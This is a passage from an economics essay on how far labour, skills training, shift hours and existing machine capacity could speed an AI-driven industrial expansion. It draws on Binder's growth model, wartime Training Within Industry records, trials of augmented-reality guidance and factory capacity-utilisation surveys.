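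| Increase in energy output | Free labour, present utilisation | Priced labour, present utilisation | Priced labour, plants running around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4× | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8× | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Free labour brings the first doubling forward by 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. Running every plant around the clock brings it forward by almost two years. Later doublings come faster, as they do in the two-industry economy, because by then the mix of industries is close to the best.

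All these times would be longer in practice, because Binder assumes that new capital starts work as soon as someone pays for it. Scrapping surplus buildings and equipment for their parts would save a few months at most.

### Where human workers fit in

Extra workers can still be useful despite these results, because until robots are plentiful, plants need people to keep them running around the clock. In the lathe workshop, going from five shifts a week to 18 took most of the 55 additional workers. The two years that Binder's planner gains from longer hours are therefore a rough measure of what extra workers could be worth. The ten weeks gained from free labour show only that the cost of workers matters little once they are there.

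There could be enough people to stand in for robots for some time. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. If each robot does the work of four employees, that many would do the work of 80 million people, roughly half the number now working in the United States. People could not do all of that work, since many must stay in hospitals, schools and other services that AI would not fully take over. But they could do a good part of it in the first two or three years, when there would be far fewer robots to replace.

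Binder did not design the model to answer this question, though, and an important limitation is that each industry uses workers and machines in fixed proportions. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero within each industry in this model. With priced labour, robots take over the workers' share of the job at a set number of dollars of robot per dollar of output. A plant still cannot produce more by putting more people on the same machines for the same hours. The eleventh worker in the workshop, who added nine shafts a shift by carrying bars, would add nothing in the model because Binder assumed fixed proportions.

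Some of the gain from helpers enters the model indirectly. The second level of utilisation, full capacity within existing shifts, covers machines that stand idle while the plant is open, and it raises the maximum rate with free labour from 0.61 to 0.77. But the model takes that increase from managers' survey answers about how much they could produce, so it cannot show how many workers the increase would require or whether adding more would raise the rate further.

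The model also leaves out today's shortage of workers, which is when extra labour matters most. Every figure in it describes an economy with as much labour as it can use, so the difference between 0.56 and 0.61 reflects only a change from cheap labour to free labour. Going from scarce labour to plentiful labour would be a larger change, but the table doesn't show how large.

Past production methods give some idea of how far labour can replace machines if there is time to rebuild. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with US tables going back to 1947 and found that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since then. Firms saved labour by installing more machinery, so each dollar of output now needs more capital. In Binder's illustration, a 1947 steel mill might employ fifty people where a modern one employs five, but use less capital per tonne. Binder therefore expects a fully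 automated economy to grow considerably faster if it can change its production methods.

However, that kind of substitution mostly has to wait for new plants. Sending 45 more people to the modern mill would not make its furnace melt more steel. Fixed proportions are therefore a better approximation in the short run, with existing machines, than over ten years. The approximation is good for a steel furnace or a chemical plant but poor for wire-harness assembly or repair work.

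Other simplifications make Binder's estimates too optimistic about machines. The transition model has only 71 industries, so it groups makers of machine tools with makers of tractors and air conditioners, as if each could instantly do the others' work. A shortage of a particular grinding machine or bearing could hold up a whole chain of production without appearing in the results. Binder has acknowledged that a larger industry could hide a shortage of chip-making capacity in this way. The model's planner also foresees every shortage and invests in advance, whereas real investors might put too much money into robot assembly and too little into the foundries that supply it. Trade could relieve shortages in one country, since American firms can buy machine tools from Japan or Germany, but only while other countries are not also trying to expand.

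Binder's expectation that more people might take factory jobs during the boom is a judgement about markets, not a result of the model, in which labour is automated from the start. It is still consistent with the model, which shows a large gain from underused plants, and at that stage only people could staff them.

Binder's figures also suggest that machines would run short before people did. Binder argues that if humans had to keep doing one task in twenty, the workers released from the other nineteen could support a twentyfold increase in production. People would have to do a much larger share than that before robots arrive. But even if half of all tasks still needed a person, by the same reasoning today's workforce could support twice today's production. Existing capital, running at emergency capacity, could support only about a third more on average. People would run short first only if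 more than three-quarters of the work still needed them, or if many of those who changed jobs did the new work badly.

In Binder's model, a tenfold increase in output from the same capital would correspond to a maximum growth rate of nearly 7 a year, with the economy doubling every five weeks. Even if plants never stopped for maintenance, the rate would reach only 1.38. Forethought, however, allows a few years for the tenfold increase. By then there would be many new machines, and in Binder's fastest case energy output reaches eight times its present level in 4.9 years. The two estimates are similar in size, but in Binder's case most of the increase comes from building more capital, and only a small part from working the present stock harder.

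## The view that skills and coordination run out first

Some observers expect shortages of skill and coordination to hold back output before shortages of workers or machines do. A factory with hundreds of applicants can still stand idle because nobody on the shift knows how to get a particular machine working again. Binder's comparison of people with machines, by contrast, treats workers as largely interchangeable.

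Timothy B. Lee, who writes about technology at Understanding AI, made a similar argument in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR. They discussed how soon AI could run its own mines, factories and power stations without people. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. Many of Lee's reasons also apply to former office workers, because novices lack the same experience that robots lack.

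### Lee's case and Cotra's replies

Lee's main example is chip plants. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because the plants depend on tacit knowledge, or know-how that nobody has written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings prevent a certain fault on a certain machine.

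Moving office workers into industry would be a much milder test, since the experienced staff would still be there, though it would be difficult to spread them over more shifts and plants. Lee also doubts that a chip plant would run much faster with different workers, because most of its routine tasks are probably automated already. If so, newcomers would add little to chip output, however well they learned the job.

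Cotra replied that AI companies would train their systems in this knowledge, because they already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply. She also expects future AI to learn unfamiliar jobs quickly. It could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Either kind of learning would help a novice with a headset, and an AI could pass on what it learned to every novice at once. But trial and error takes time on real machines. If each change of settings takes a day to show its effect, testing 100 changes on one machine takes 100 days. Ten machines could test them in ten days, but would make few good parts during that time. A smarter AI would save time only by needing fewer trials.

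Lee also argues that geography matters, because someone has to climb the telephone poles, crawl under the floors to connect cables and attend to the mine in Chile, even if robots do 99% of the work at each place. If each machine needs a technician for one hour in eight, one technician can look after eight machines in the same hall, but eight machines at eight different mines need eight technicians.

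For this reason, Lee thinks a society run by AI, with people following instructions through earpieces, would need tens of millions of workers. Cotra thought thousands might be enough alongside millions of robots, though she guessed today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. The United States alone has that many workers, but spare workers in one place can't fill a gap in another.

Lee also doubts that people would accept an AI telling them exactly what to do, and said he hoped they wouldn't. He was talking about a whole society under AI direction, which is much more to accept than a factory job with a headset. Many people already follow detailed instructions at work. Workers' willingness to take them from an AI would probably depend on the pay, what other jobs were available and whether they could argue with the instructions.

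### Getting people to the plants

A household can move within weeks if it has somewhere to live, so housing near the plant may be the limit. Suppose a factory with 1,000 workers on a single weekday shift goes to 18 shifts a week, each with the same number of workers. If each person works five shifts a week, it needs 3,600 workers. A large city could supply the other 2,600 from within commuting distance, but a small town would need new homes, and building them would take construction crews away from building factories and power stations. Buses and temporary housing would help.

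Workers face high estimated costs when they change industry. In *Trade Liberalization and Labor Market Dynamics*, Dix-Carneiro (2011) estimated a model of the Brazilian labour market and found a median cost of 1.4 to 2.7 times average annual wages, with wide variation between people. One reason was that experience in one sector was only partly useful in another. At the US median wage of about $51,000, the same ratios would give $70,000 to $140,000 per worker. That is a large sum, though well below the $400,000 or more of equipment behind each manufacturing worker.

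Models of this kind infer the cost from how rarely people move for better pay, so it includes reluctance to leave a familiar job as well as expenses. Someone who has lost an office job has less to give up. Soenarjo (2024) found that displaced workers who changed industry at first earned 10 percentage points less than those who stayed, but overtook them within two years. In data from Washington state, an extra $10 a week in benefits raised the share who changed industry by half a percentage point. But these workers chose to switch, and a mass move would include many who were less suited to their new work.

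A mass move could also overwhelm the training system. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models retraining as a queue:

completions per year = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

Here *Z* is the most people the system can retrain in a year, *U* is the number in training or waiting for it, and *ρ* is the yearly rate at which each would finish without congestion. Completions rise in proportion to *U* while it is small, then level off towards *Z* as *U* grows and people wait longer. When *ρU* is three times *Z*, each person finishes at about a third of the uncongested rate.

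Levy Yeyati compares a slow and a fast path to the same level of automation. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level on the slow path, and 4.4 years on the fast one. The system can retrain 2.625% of the workforce a year. For the United States, that would be about 4.4 million people, while displacement on the fast path would peak at more than 14 million a year. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force permanently rises from 8% on the slow path to 26% on the fast one, so about a fifth fewer of them end up in new jobs.

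Levy Yeyati assumes that capacity, setting it equal to the peak displacement on the slow path. The model also assumes that wages fall in the industries that take in workers, but a boom in robot-making should raise wages there and persuade more people to stay. If AI did the teaching, a shortage of instructors would matter much less. Trainees would still need machines to practise on, though, and factories might want those machines for production.

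### How long machinists take to train

Machinists and toolmakers are among the most important workers for expanding factory equipment production, and there are few of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers* (2026) counts 288,300 US machinists in 2025 and 56,700 tool and die makers, who make the moulds, dies and special tools that other factories use. Their work can require accuracy to a ten-thousandth of an inch.

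AJAC, a training provider, says in *Machinist occupations* that its machinist apprenticeship takes four years and 8,000 hours on the job. An older official guide, *How to Become a Machinist or Tool and Die Maker*, gives four or five years as the time needed to fully train a tool and die maker. If every machinist took on one apprentice, the number of machinists would double in four years. Apprentices working 60 hours a week instead of 40 could finish their 8,000 hours in a little over two and a half years. They would be useful long before that, because trainees usually start as machine operators and take on harder work as they learn.

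The United States faced this problem during the Second World War. In 1941 the Social Security Administration reported that there was no time to train inexperienced people as machinists, coppersmiths or ship fitters. Vocational schools could give refresher courses to skilled workers who had gone rusty during the Depression, but the number of such workers was limited.

### Splitting skilled jobs into simpler ones

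The government had set up Training Within Industry in August 1940 to help war contractors make new workers productive quickly. The service's first assignment was to find 350 more lens grinders, whose trade took five years or more to learn. According to *How to Quickly Multiply Skilled Workers*, which retells a 1946 report by the service's director, C. R. Dooley, the team divided lens grinding into 20 operations and found that only a few needed great precision. They proposed training novices in the 14 easier operations and leaving the rest to experienced grinders.

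For each of the easier operations, an experienced worker broke the task into steps and picked out the "key points" that determined the quality of the lens. An instructor then demonstrated the task, explained those points and let the novice try the simple parts before the whole task. Training time fell from 60 months to less than four, according to AllAboutLean's *More on TWI*, a summary of the service's final report.

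In four months, though, the novices learned only part of the trade, and someone who knew the rest still had to work on every lens. If all 20 operations took the same time, experienced grinders who gave up the 14 easy ones could do the other six on about 3.3 times as many lenses. Beyond that, experienced grinders would again be in short supply.

The Wright Corporation used the same approach on a much larger scale at a new aircraft engine plant in Lockland, Ohio. Training Within Industry's *Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant* (1941) describes a factory that would need 10,000 employees and machined most parts to within two ten-thousandths of an inch. Wright could not find enough craftsmen, so it split their jobs into single production operations and trained people for each.

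| Job | Training before starting work | Training on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Machine operator | 4 weeks, of which 3 on one type of machine | 6–8 weeks beside an experienced operator |
| Foundry core maker | None | About half of full efficiency after 4 weeks (expected) |
| Engine assembler or tester | 10 weeks (300 hours) | Further training for testers |

A machine operator qualified in 10 to 12 weeks, while a machinist today takes four years. The operator could run one kind of machine and learned to set it up only later, as a first step towards promotion. Wright also selected trainees using tests of intelligence, temperament and mechanical ability. Its own school admitted only high school or vocational school graduates, many of whom had worked in machine shops, usually about ten years earlier. Today's office workers would have the schooling but rarely the shop experience.

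The short courses filled the factory slowly. Wright's school and a public vocational school together trained 100 machine operators a week, so they would need a year to supply the 5,200 Wright wanted from them. A separate school for assemblers and testers needed 65 weeks to train about 2,000, even with classes in three shifts running until 6:45 in the morning. The number of training places limited how fast workers could be trained, as in Levy Yeyati's queue but on a smaller scale.

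AI could make it easier to split jobs. In 1940, an experienced worker had to analyse each operation, and a supervisor had to learn how to teach it. An AI that had watched many experts could suggest the key points for thousands of operations and explain them through a headset. Modern machine tools also help because a computer program controls the cut. An AI could write the program while the novice clamped the metal and checked that the tool was correct.

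### Supervisors, teachers and night shifts

Wright brought more than 200 supervisors and other key staff to Lockland from its older plants and picked another 100 team leaders from a three-month course. Together they made up about three of every 100 employees. At the same ratio, five million new factory workers would need 150,000 experienced people to lead them. Taking those people from existing plants would weaken those plants. At Wright's main factory in New Jersey, promotions took so many people out of some departments that the company stopped promoting for a time.

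According to Huntzinger's *The Roots of Lean*, Training Within Industry began by sending consultants to individual plants but soon had more requests than it could handle. Many plants had promoted unqualified people to supervisor because they had nobody better. The service therefore switched to standard courses for supervisors, each with five two-hour sessions. The courses covered teaching a job, improving how it was done and dealing with workers. By 1945 the service had issued 1.75 million certificates at more than 16,000 plants and unions.

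Teaching also takes skilled workers away from production. Wright's school had 30 instructors, chosen from the company's best machinists, for about 200 trainees at a time. Over the four-week course, each trainee took up roughly 0.6 weeks of an instructor's time. Each then spent about seven weeks beside an experienced operator. If teaching reduced the operator's output by a quarter, that would take another 1.75 weeks of skilled work, bringing the total to about 2.4 weeks per trainee.

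Doubling the workforce in a trade would then take up about 5% of its existing members' working year, most of it in the first two or three months. An employer could easily accept that loss for a worker who stayed a year. The loss would be much more serious in trades where training takes years, or where half the newcomers soon left and someone had to teach their replacements. AI coaching should reduce it considerably, because it could answer most routine questions and leave only the unusual ones to experienced workers.

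Night work also raises the demand for experts. Of the 18 weekly shifts in the lathe workshop, 13 fall outside weekday daytime. If every shift needs a tool-setter who can deal with faults, the workshop has to employ about four instead of one. Lee made a similar point about chip plants, where someone with very specific knowledge has to be there at night in case a machine fails. An AI that could guide a novice through the repair would be especially valuable on those shifts, perhaps with one human expert on call for several plants.

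Tiredness would probably matter less. If people produced 10% less per hour at night, and a third of all shifts were night shifts, output would be only about 3% lower. Recruitment could be harder. Anderson, who studied women's working hours in 13 American plants during the war, wrote that employers had to consider their workers' many responsibilities outside the factory. Anderson also noted that the war gave people reasons beyond money to stay in their jobs. A company building robots could not count on that, especially if its workers expected the robots to replace them.

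### Parts arriving out of sequence

A trained worker with a free workbench can't finish a robot that is missing a gearbox. Suppose a robot needs 100 different parts, and each arrives on time 99% of the time, independently of the others. All 100 will arrive on time for only 37% of robots. If each part were on time 99.9% of the time, that share would be 90%.

Factories normally deal with this by keeping a stock of each part. Building up a few weeks' stock takes time and uses parts that could go into robots now. A stock helps when parts sometimes arrive late, but not when the supplier is already making as many as it can. In that case, adding assemblers would only increase the number of half-built robots.

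Better planning can help a good deal with ordinary delays. An AI with access to every supplier's schedule could warn an assembly plant of a late shipment and move its workers to other tasks that day. The remaining delays would mostly come from a shortage of capacity, such as too few machines for grinding gears. To people on the assembly floor, these delays could look like poor coordination.

### What evaluations of the wartime programme found

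Training Within Industry surveyed plants several times during the war. In the last survey, in September 1945, 86% of plants reported that production had risen by at least 25%, and all reported that training time had fallen by at least 25%, according to figures Huntzinger reprints. But wartime plants were also gaining orders, workers and equipment, and the surveys did not compare them with plants without the training.

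Bianchi and Giorcelli (2021), in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, made that comparison. They collected records for all 11,575 firms that applied to the programme. These firms employed 40% of US manufacturing workers in 1939. The service had too few instructors, so 48% of the applicants got no training. Before the programme, the trained and untrained firms were similar and their performance followed similar trends, so the untrained firms are a good comparison group.

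Within a year, productivity was 6% higher at the trained firms than at the untrained ones, and after ten years it was 27% higher. Sales were 5.3% higher in the first year and 16% higher after ten. Suppliers and customers of the trained firms also became more productive. Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023) reproduced the study's main findings in a comment, *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, and got similar results with other statistical methods.

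These results measure what the courses for managers and supervisors added, not the total value of splitting up skilled jobs, which untrained firms could also do. They are still a useful check on the tenfold estimate, which assumes that better-run organisations would triple output. One of the largest management programmes on record achieved a gain of 6% in a year. AI could help far more than a few ten-hour courses, since it could advise every worker all day. But the slow rise from 6% to 27% suggests that firms need years to get the full benefit of better methods, even with good instruction.

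### Trials of AI guidance

Software can already produce the kind of instructions that AI-directed labour would need. *Guided Reality* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes the steps of a task and chooses a visual aid for each one. Vision models locate the relevant knob or button, and an augmented-reality headset overlays the aid in the right place on the wearer's view of the real scene. The developers tried the system with 16 people on real-world tasks.

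Pietschmann, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing User Performance and Human Factors through Visual Guidance*, measured how much such graphics help. They asked 29 people to build a Lego car in 63 steps as fast as they could. All wore headsets that showed the instructions on a virtual screen. Nine people had only the screen, ten also saw arrows and holograms marking each part and its place, and another ten saw the same graphics, but these disappeared when their hands came close.

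The guidance cut assembly time by 31%, so people worked about 1.45 times as fast, but they also made significantly more mistakes. The gain in speed was statistically significant only for the group whose graphics disappeared. Guidance had no significant effect on mental effort or motivation. Earlier trials cited in the paper had conflicting results, including one that found no gain in speed and another that found no reduction in errors.

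Extra mistakes matter most where machines are scarce. A misplaced Lego brick takes seconds to fix, but a shaft that a novice cuts too thin is scrap, and the lathe time used on it is wasted. If speeding up the work raised the share of spoiled shafts from 2% to 10%, a workshop whose machines were already at full capacity would make about 8% fewer good ones.

A trial with professionals was more encouraging. In *New workers or new tasks* (2026), 34 naval maintenance workers completed 3,128 small tasks, some with instructions on a desktop computer and some with augmented reality. They were faster with augmented reality, especially if they were inexperienced or had just switched to a different type of task. Both would often be true of former office workers. The researchers nevertheless recommend slower training with written instructions for anyone who will later have to work without augmented reality.

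Neither of those trials tested a conversational AI. The closest trial that did is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five practical tasks that required steady hands, sterile technique and specialised equipment. Researchers randomly assigned participants to use the internet either alone or with the leading AI models of the time. Few in either group completed the full sequence of core tasks, and the AI group did not do significantly better.

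This is a poor result for AI as a teacher of manual skills, but participants used the models on laptops and had to decide for themselves what to ask. In Shulman's proposal, the AI watches through a camera and steps in before the worker makes a mistake. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. But watching someone work has its own difficulties. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the technology, lists problems in industrial assembly with preparing the instructions, tracking objects, making feedback readable and fitting the glasses into production.

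None of these trials put novices on machine tools or followed them for a year of factory work. They support a moderate gain in speed on tasks with clear steps, but they leave open whether AI can quickly teach a novice to judge a cut by its sound or a joint by its feel.

### How long each obstacle would last

The evidence allows rough estimates of how long each obstacle would hold output back, though they involve a good deal of judgement.

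| Obstacle | Likely duration | What AI direction could change |
|---|---|---|
| Moving house | Weeks where there is housing, a year or more where there isn't | Very little |
| Learning one operation | 2–3 months | Could shorten it to weeks for simple work |
| Too few training places | A year or more | Could replace most instructors, but not practice machines |
| Too few supervisors | Several months to a year | Could take over planning and routine instruction, but not disputes |
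| Skilled workers busy teaching | 2–3 months after each wave of hiring | Could take over most of the teaching |
| Staffing nights and weekends | Months | Could supply expert advice, but not willing workers |
| Late parts | Weeks to months, longer if a supplier is at its limit | Could reduce ordinary delays |
| Full machinist or toolmaker skills | About 4 years | Could reduce the need for them by guiding novices through more of the work |
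| Tacit knowledge in chip plants | Years | Uncertain |

Most of these delays would overlap, because people can move, train and wait for parts at the same time. A plant that hired many newcomers might produce little more for the first two or three months. After that, output should rise quickly in work that managers can split into simple operations. By the end of the first year, most such plants would probably have enough competent operators to keep their machines busy, and the number of machines would again limit output.

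Skills could limit output for longer in trades whose work is hard to divide. Toolmaking, with 56,700 workers, is a likely example. A factory switching to robot parts needs new moulds, dies and fixtures before its operators can start. If AI could guide novices through half of a toolmaker's work, the existing toolmakers could support about twice as much toolmaking. If it could guide them through only a tenth, the gain would be about 11%, and thousands of new operators might have to wait for their tools.

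## How much more existing machines could produce

A factory with enough competent workers can get more out of its existing machines by running them for more hours or by putting more people on each one. Running hours are capped at 168 a week, and the gain from adding people is limited by how well workers can substitute for machines. For Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold estimate to hold with today's machines, the two gains multiplied together would have to reach ten.

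### Full production and emergency production

The best evidence on hours comes from American factory managers. Every quarter, the US Census Bureau asks managers at about 7,500 plants what their plants produced and what they could have produced under two sets of conditions. The Bureau's survey form, *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization* (2017), defines both sets of conditions.

| | Full production | National emergency production |
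|---|---|---|
| Machines | Only those in place and ready to run | All of them, including those that need reconditioning |
| Hours | Shifts and overtime the plant could sustain in the long run | As close to 168 hours a week as possible |
| Downtime | Normal | Minimal |
| Labour, materials and power | Fully available | Fully available to the plant and to its suppliers |
| Products | Same mix as now | Mix may change |

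The second column is the source of the emergency capacity in Binder's growth model. The military has an interest in this measure, and the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US armed forces, pays for the survey jointly with the Federal Reserve. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Methodology*, the emergency question was dropped from the form in 2007, when the Department of Defense stopped contributing, and the department asked for it again in 2009.

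*The AI Industrial Explosion* describes full production as what plants could make within their present shifts, but managers filling in the form can also count output from any extra shifts they could sustain. Part of the gain that the paper attributes to busier machines therefore probably comes from longer hours.

Plants could not all reach the emergency level quickly. Each plant reports on the form how long it would need if the government gave it priority, and the possible answers range from less than three months to more than a year.

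### Current rates and what they imply

Utilisation is actual output as a share of possible output, so 1 divided by utilisation is the factor by which output could rise. A plant at 80% utilisation could make 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much.

The Federal Reserve uses the survey to help estimate each industry's capacity, which is how much it could produce on a realistic work schedule. This is close to full production as the survey defines it. US manufacturing ran at 75.8% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Capacity Utilization* (2026) in FRED, the Federal Reserve's public database.

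China makes nearly all humanoid robots, so its machinery and electronics plants matter at least as much. *Industrial Capacity Utilization Rate in the Second Quarter of 2026* (National Bureau of Statistics of China, 2026) gives an overall rate for manufacturing, and *China Industrial Capacity Usage at Over 2-Year Low* (Ferrer, 2026) adds rates for machinery and electronics. Comparisons between the countries are rough because their statisticians may define capacity differently.

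| Industry | Utilisation in mid-2026 | Output at full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| US manufacturing | 75.8% | 1.32× |
| US mining | 86.1% | 1.16× |
| US utilities | 70% | 1.43× |
| Chinese manufacturing | 73.5% | 1.36× |
| Chinese general equipment (machinery) | 80.1% | 1.25× |
| Chinese computers and electronics | 78.7% | 1.27× |
| Chinese coal mining | 61.2% | 1.63× |

Chinese machinery and electronics plants, which would matter most for robots, have less room to raise output than Chinese manufacturing as a whole. The 43% figure for US utilities is misleading because power companies keep spare capacity for peak hours and could not sell that much more all day. But factories that added night shifts would use most of their extra power when other demand is low.

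*Can Tariffs Spur Higher Factory Floor Utilization?* (Braun, Decker and Kamal, 2025) compares each American industry's utilisation in late 2024 with its highest level of the previous ten years. Iron and steel and household appliances were both around 10 percentage points or more below their peaks. If carmakers returned to their average utilisation of the 1990s, they would build about 1.7 million more vehicles a year, an increase of more than 15%.

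Whole economies don't reach 100% of capacity in normal times, because some plants always have too few orders, a broken machine or the wrong products. In the boom of 1994–95, US manufacturing peaked at 84.6%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026). Reaching that level again would raise output by 12% from the second quarter of 2026, much less than the 32% in the table.

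A wave of new workers and a rush of orders could take output past full production towards the emergency level. Binder's growth rates, which rely on managers' emergency estimates, imply about a third more output from all US capital, including mines and power stations. Managers' estimates have weaknesses, though. The survey is voluntary, and usually only 40–45% of plants answer. Managers whose plants close at night or at weekends have to guess how much they would make without stopping. On the form, the U.S. Census Bureau tells managers to assume their present products when they estimate full production, but in its *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization FAQs* it tells plants with several products to base both their full-production and emergency estimates on the most expensive one, which could inflate the value of what they say they could make.

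A larger problem is that the managers' answers add up to more than all the plants could produce at the same time, because each manager assumes that materials are available. Suppose every machine shop in a country could double its output if it had the steel, but the steel mills could produce only 15% more. Together, the shops could then make only about 15% more, unless they wasted less metal or took steel from other users.

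### Plants that already run around the clock

One objection to expecting large gains from extra shifts is that metal and chemical plants, and many mines, which are at the start of the supply chain, already run day and night. Extra shifts would then help mainly in machining and assembly, which would soon run short of materials.

Older records from the Census Bureau's survey largely support this. Mattey and Strongin, in *Factor Utilization and Margins for Adjusting Output*, analysed 16,812 reports that plants filed between 1979 and 1988. About a quarter of the plants ran 24 hours a day, seven days a week, and most of those were in a few industries. Mattey and Strongin sorted the industries into three groups. Continuous processors, such as blast furnaces, would run nearly around the clock at full capacity. Industries with variable hours, such as car assembly, changed their opening hours the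 most from year to year. The third group contained all other industries.

Multiplying each group's average days by its average shifts, at eight hours a shift, gives its approximate opening hours. The last row compares these with the 144 hours a week that the lathe workshop could sustain.

| | Continuous processors | Variable hours | Other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open seven days a week | 84% | 5% | 15% |
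| Three shifts a day | 90% | 32% | 49% |
| Hours open per week | about 155 | about 85 | about 98 |
| Hours open at the capacity managers reported | about 161 | about 107 | about 111 |
| Possible gain from a 144-hour week | none | 1.7× | 1.5× |

Even at what managers considered full capacity, many plants would have been idle for much of the week. In the industries with variable hours, 58% would have opened only five days a week. The survey's instructions limited managers to the number of shifts their plant could reasonably attain "in your community", so a manager in a town with few spare workers could not count a third shift. A large supply of newcomers would remove that limit. Running plants in these industries 144 hours a week instead of the reported 107 would raise output by another third, on top of the gain from reaching full capacity.

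These data are about forty years old, and factories have changed much since then, but the difference between industries remains. Braun and colleagues found that in late 2024 American oil refining and basic chemicals were within about 5 percentage points of their ten-year peaks. They note that continuous processors tend to have high utilisation, which has not fallen much over time.

The objection applies less to steel. Many steel plants have several furnaces and can shut one while the others keep running, so a mill can be open all week and still make less than it could. Mattey and Strongin found that among continuous processors, differences in hours explained only 22% of the variation in how far plants fell short of capacity, and differences in the number of workers per hour another 15%. The remaining 63% probably came mostly from how fast materials flowed through the plant. Restarting an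 idle furnace could therefore raise steel output noticeably, as the gap of 10 points suggests. But if the furnace is idle for lack of orders, new orders would do more to restart it than hiring former office workers would.

Mining is harder to judge because Binder's figures for hours measure how long the average employee works, not how long mines are open. The figures come from labour statistics and put the working week at 46 hours in mining and 40 in construction. But a mine with four crews in rotation can run all week while each miner works 46 hours. If most mines already do this, Binder's most extreme case, in which all of US industry runs 168 hours a week, greatly overstates how much more they could dig. The 40-hour figure is more reasonable for construction, because most sites are empty at night.

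Other research suggests that output could rise further. Gorodnichenko and Shapiro (2011) write in *Using the Survey of Plant Capacity to Measure Capital Utilization* that by some measures the average working week of capital in US manufacturing is as low as 55 hours. Going from 55 to 144 hours would multiply output by about 2.6. The gap between 55 hours and the average of about 107 hours for the three groups above probably depends largely on how researchers average the plants. In a simple average, a one-shift workshop counts as much as a steel mill that produces a thousand times as much.

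Opening hours can also overstate the possible gain, because the machine that limits a plant's output often runs longer than the rest. Suppose a workshop runs its hardening furnace all night, with one person watching it, to process the parts its lathes cut during the day. The lathes are idle two-thirds of the time, but a night shift of machinists would only leave more parts waiting for the furnace. This may be one reason managers' emergency estimates are lower than opening hours alone would suggest.

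New shifts also take time to raise sales. Braun and colleagues cite estimates that 81 days pass on average between buying inputs and shipping the finished product. In an industry with that delay, a shift added in January would mostly add to the plant's stock of unfinished goods for the first few months.

### Wear and maintenance

A machine that runs more hours a week usually wears out in fewer years. Suppose a lathe lasts 15 years at 40 hours a week, or about 31,000 hours. At 144 hours a week it would last a little over four years. A workshop could run its lathes that hard for two or three years with little loss of output, then face a large bill for replacements just as other workshops wanted new lathes too.

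In practice, the effect is smaller than this for most capital. Binder points out that buildings and pipelines decay mainly through weather and corrosion, however much people use them. Statisticians also count a machine as having lost value when a better one appears, whether or not the old one has worn. The main exception is equipment with moving parts, which includes most of the machines that make other machines.

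Whether machines wear out with age or with use affects growth more than total output. Suppose an industry has 100 machines and makes 20 new ones a year, 10 to replace old ones and 10 as additions. If it runs its machines 50% longer, it makes 30. If machines wear out only with age, 10 still need replacing and additions double to 20, but if they wear out in proportion to use, 15 need replacing and additions rise only to 15.

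Maintenance also limits how many hours a machine can run. The lathe workshop reserves three shifts a week for it, one for every six shifts of cutting. If hard use doubled the maintenance needed per shift of cutting, the lathes could run for only 126 hours a week instead of 144. But extra workers can speed up maintenance. If a second repair crew halved the usual time, the lathes could run for about 155 hours a week, nearly 8% more than the original 144. A factory with people to spare could also inspect machines more often and keep repaired parts ready to fit.

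Stopping and restarting a furnace is expensive, so plants that run continuously have less freedom to spread out repairs and save them for one long shutdown. A plant that shuts down for a week loses a thirteenth of its quarterly output, and a larger crew that finished the repairs in half the time would recover about 4% of the quarter's output.

### More people on each running machine

How much output extra workers can add while machines are running depends on the type of plant. Mattey and Strongin describe two extremes. A pure assembly line needs a full crew on each shift and moves at a set speed, so the way to make more is to run it longer. In a pure continuous process, a small crew watches the equipment, and anyone beyond that adds nothing. In both cases, extra workers on a running machine would add almost no output.

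Real plants fall between these extremes. Across manufacturing, differences in the number of workers per hour explained about 25% of the variation in how far plants were from capacity, and differences in hours explained 37%. This suggests that many managers find a use for larger crews when they have the orders. It doesn't prove that hiring caused the extra output, because busy plants both hire more people and receive more materials.

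Economists often describe the exchange between workers and machines with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

*Y* is output, *K* the quantity of machines and *L* the quantity of labour, each set to 1 at the start. The machines' share, *a*, is the share of value added that goes to the owners of the machines at the start, and workers receive the rest. With *a* at 0.4, the first 1% of extra labour raises output by 0.6%. How quickly that gain shrinks depends on *s*, the elasticity of substitution. If *s* is zero, extra labour adds nothing, and if *s* is one, each further 1% of labour adds 0.6%, however many workers there already are.

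When *s* is below one, there is a ceiling that no amount of labour can pass. In that case *r* is negative, so *L^r* shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. With *K* still at 1, only the machines' term remains:

Y → a^(1/r) = a^(−s/(1 − s))

At *s* = 0.5, for example, the exponent is −1, so the ceiling is 1/0.4 = 2.5 times the starting output. The table shows output for different amounts of labour, with the same machines and *a* = 0.4.

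| Labour | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.32 | 1.43 | 1.48 |
| 3× | 1.41 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| 5× | 1.46 | 1.92 | 2.29 |
| 10× | 1.48 | 2.17 | 3.01 |
| Unlimited | 1.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 |

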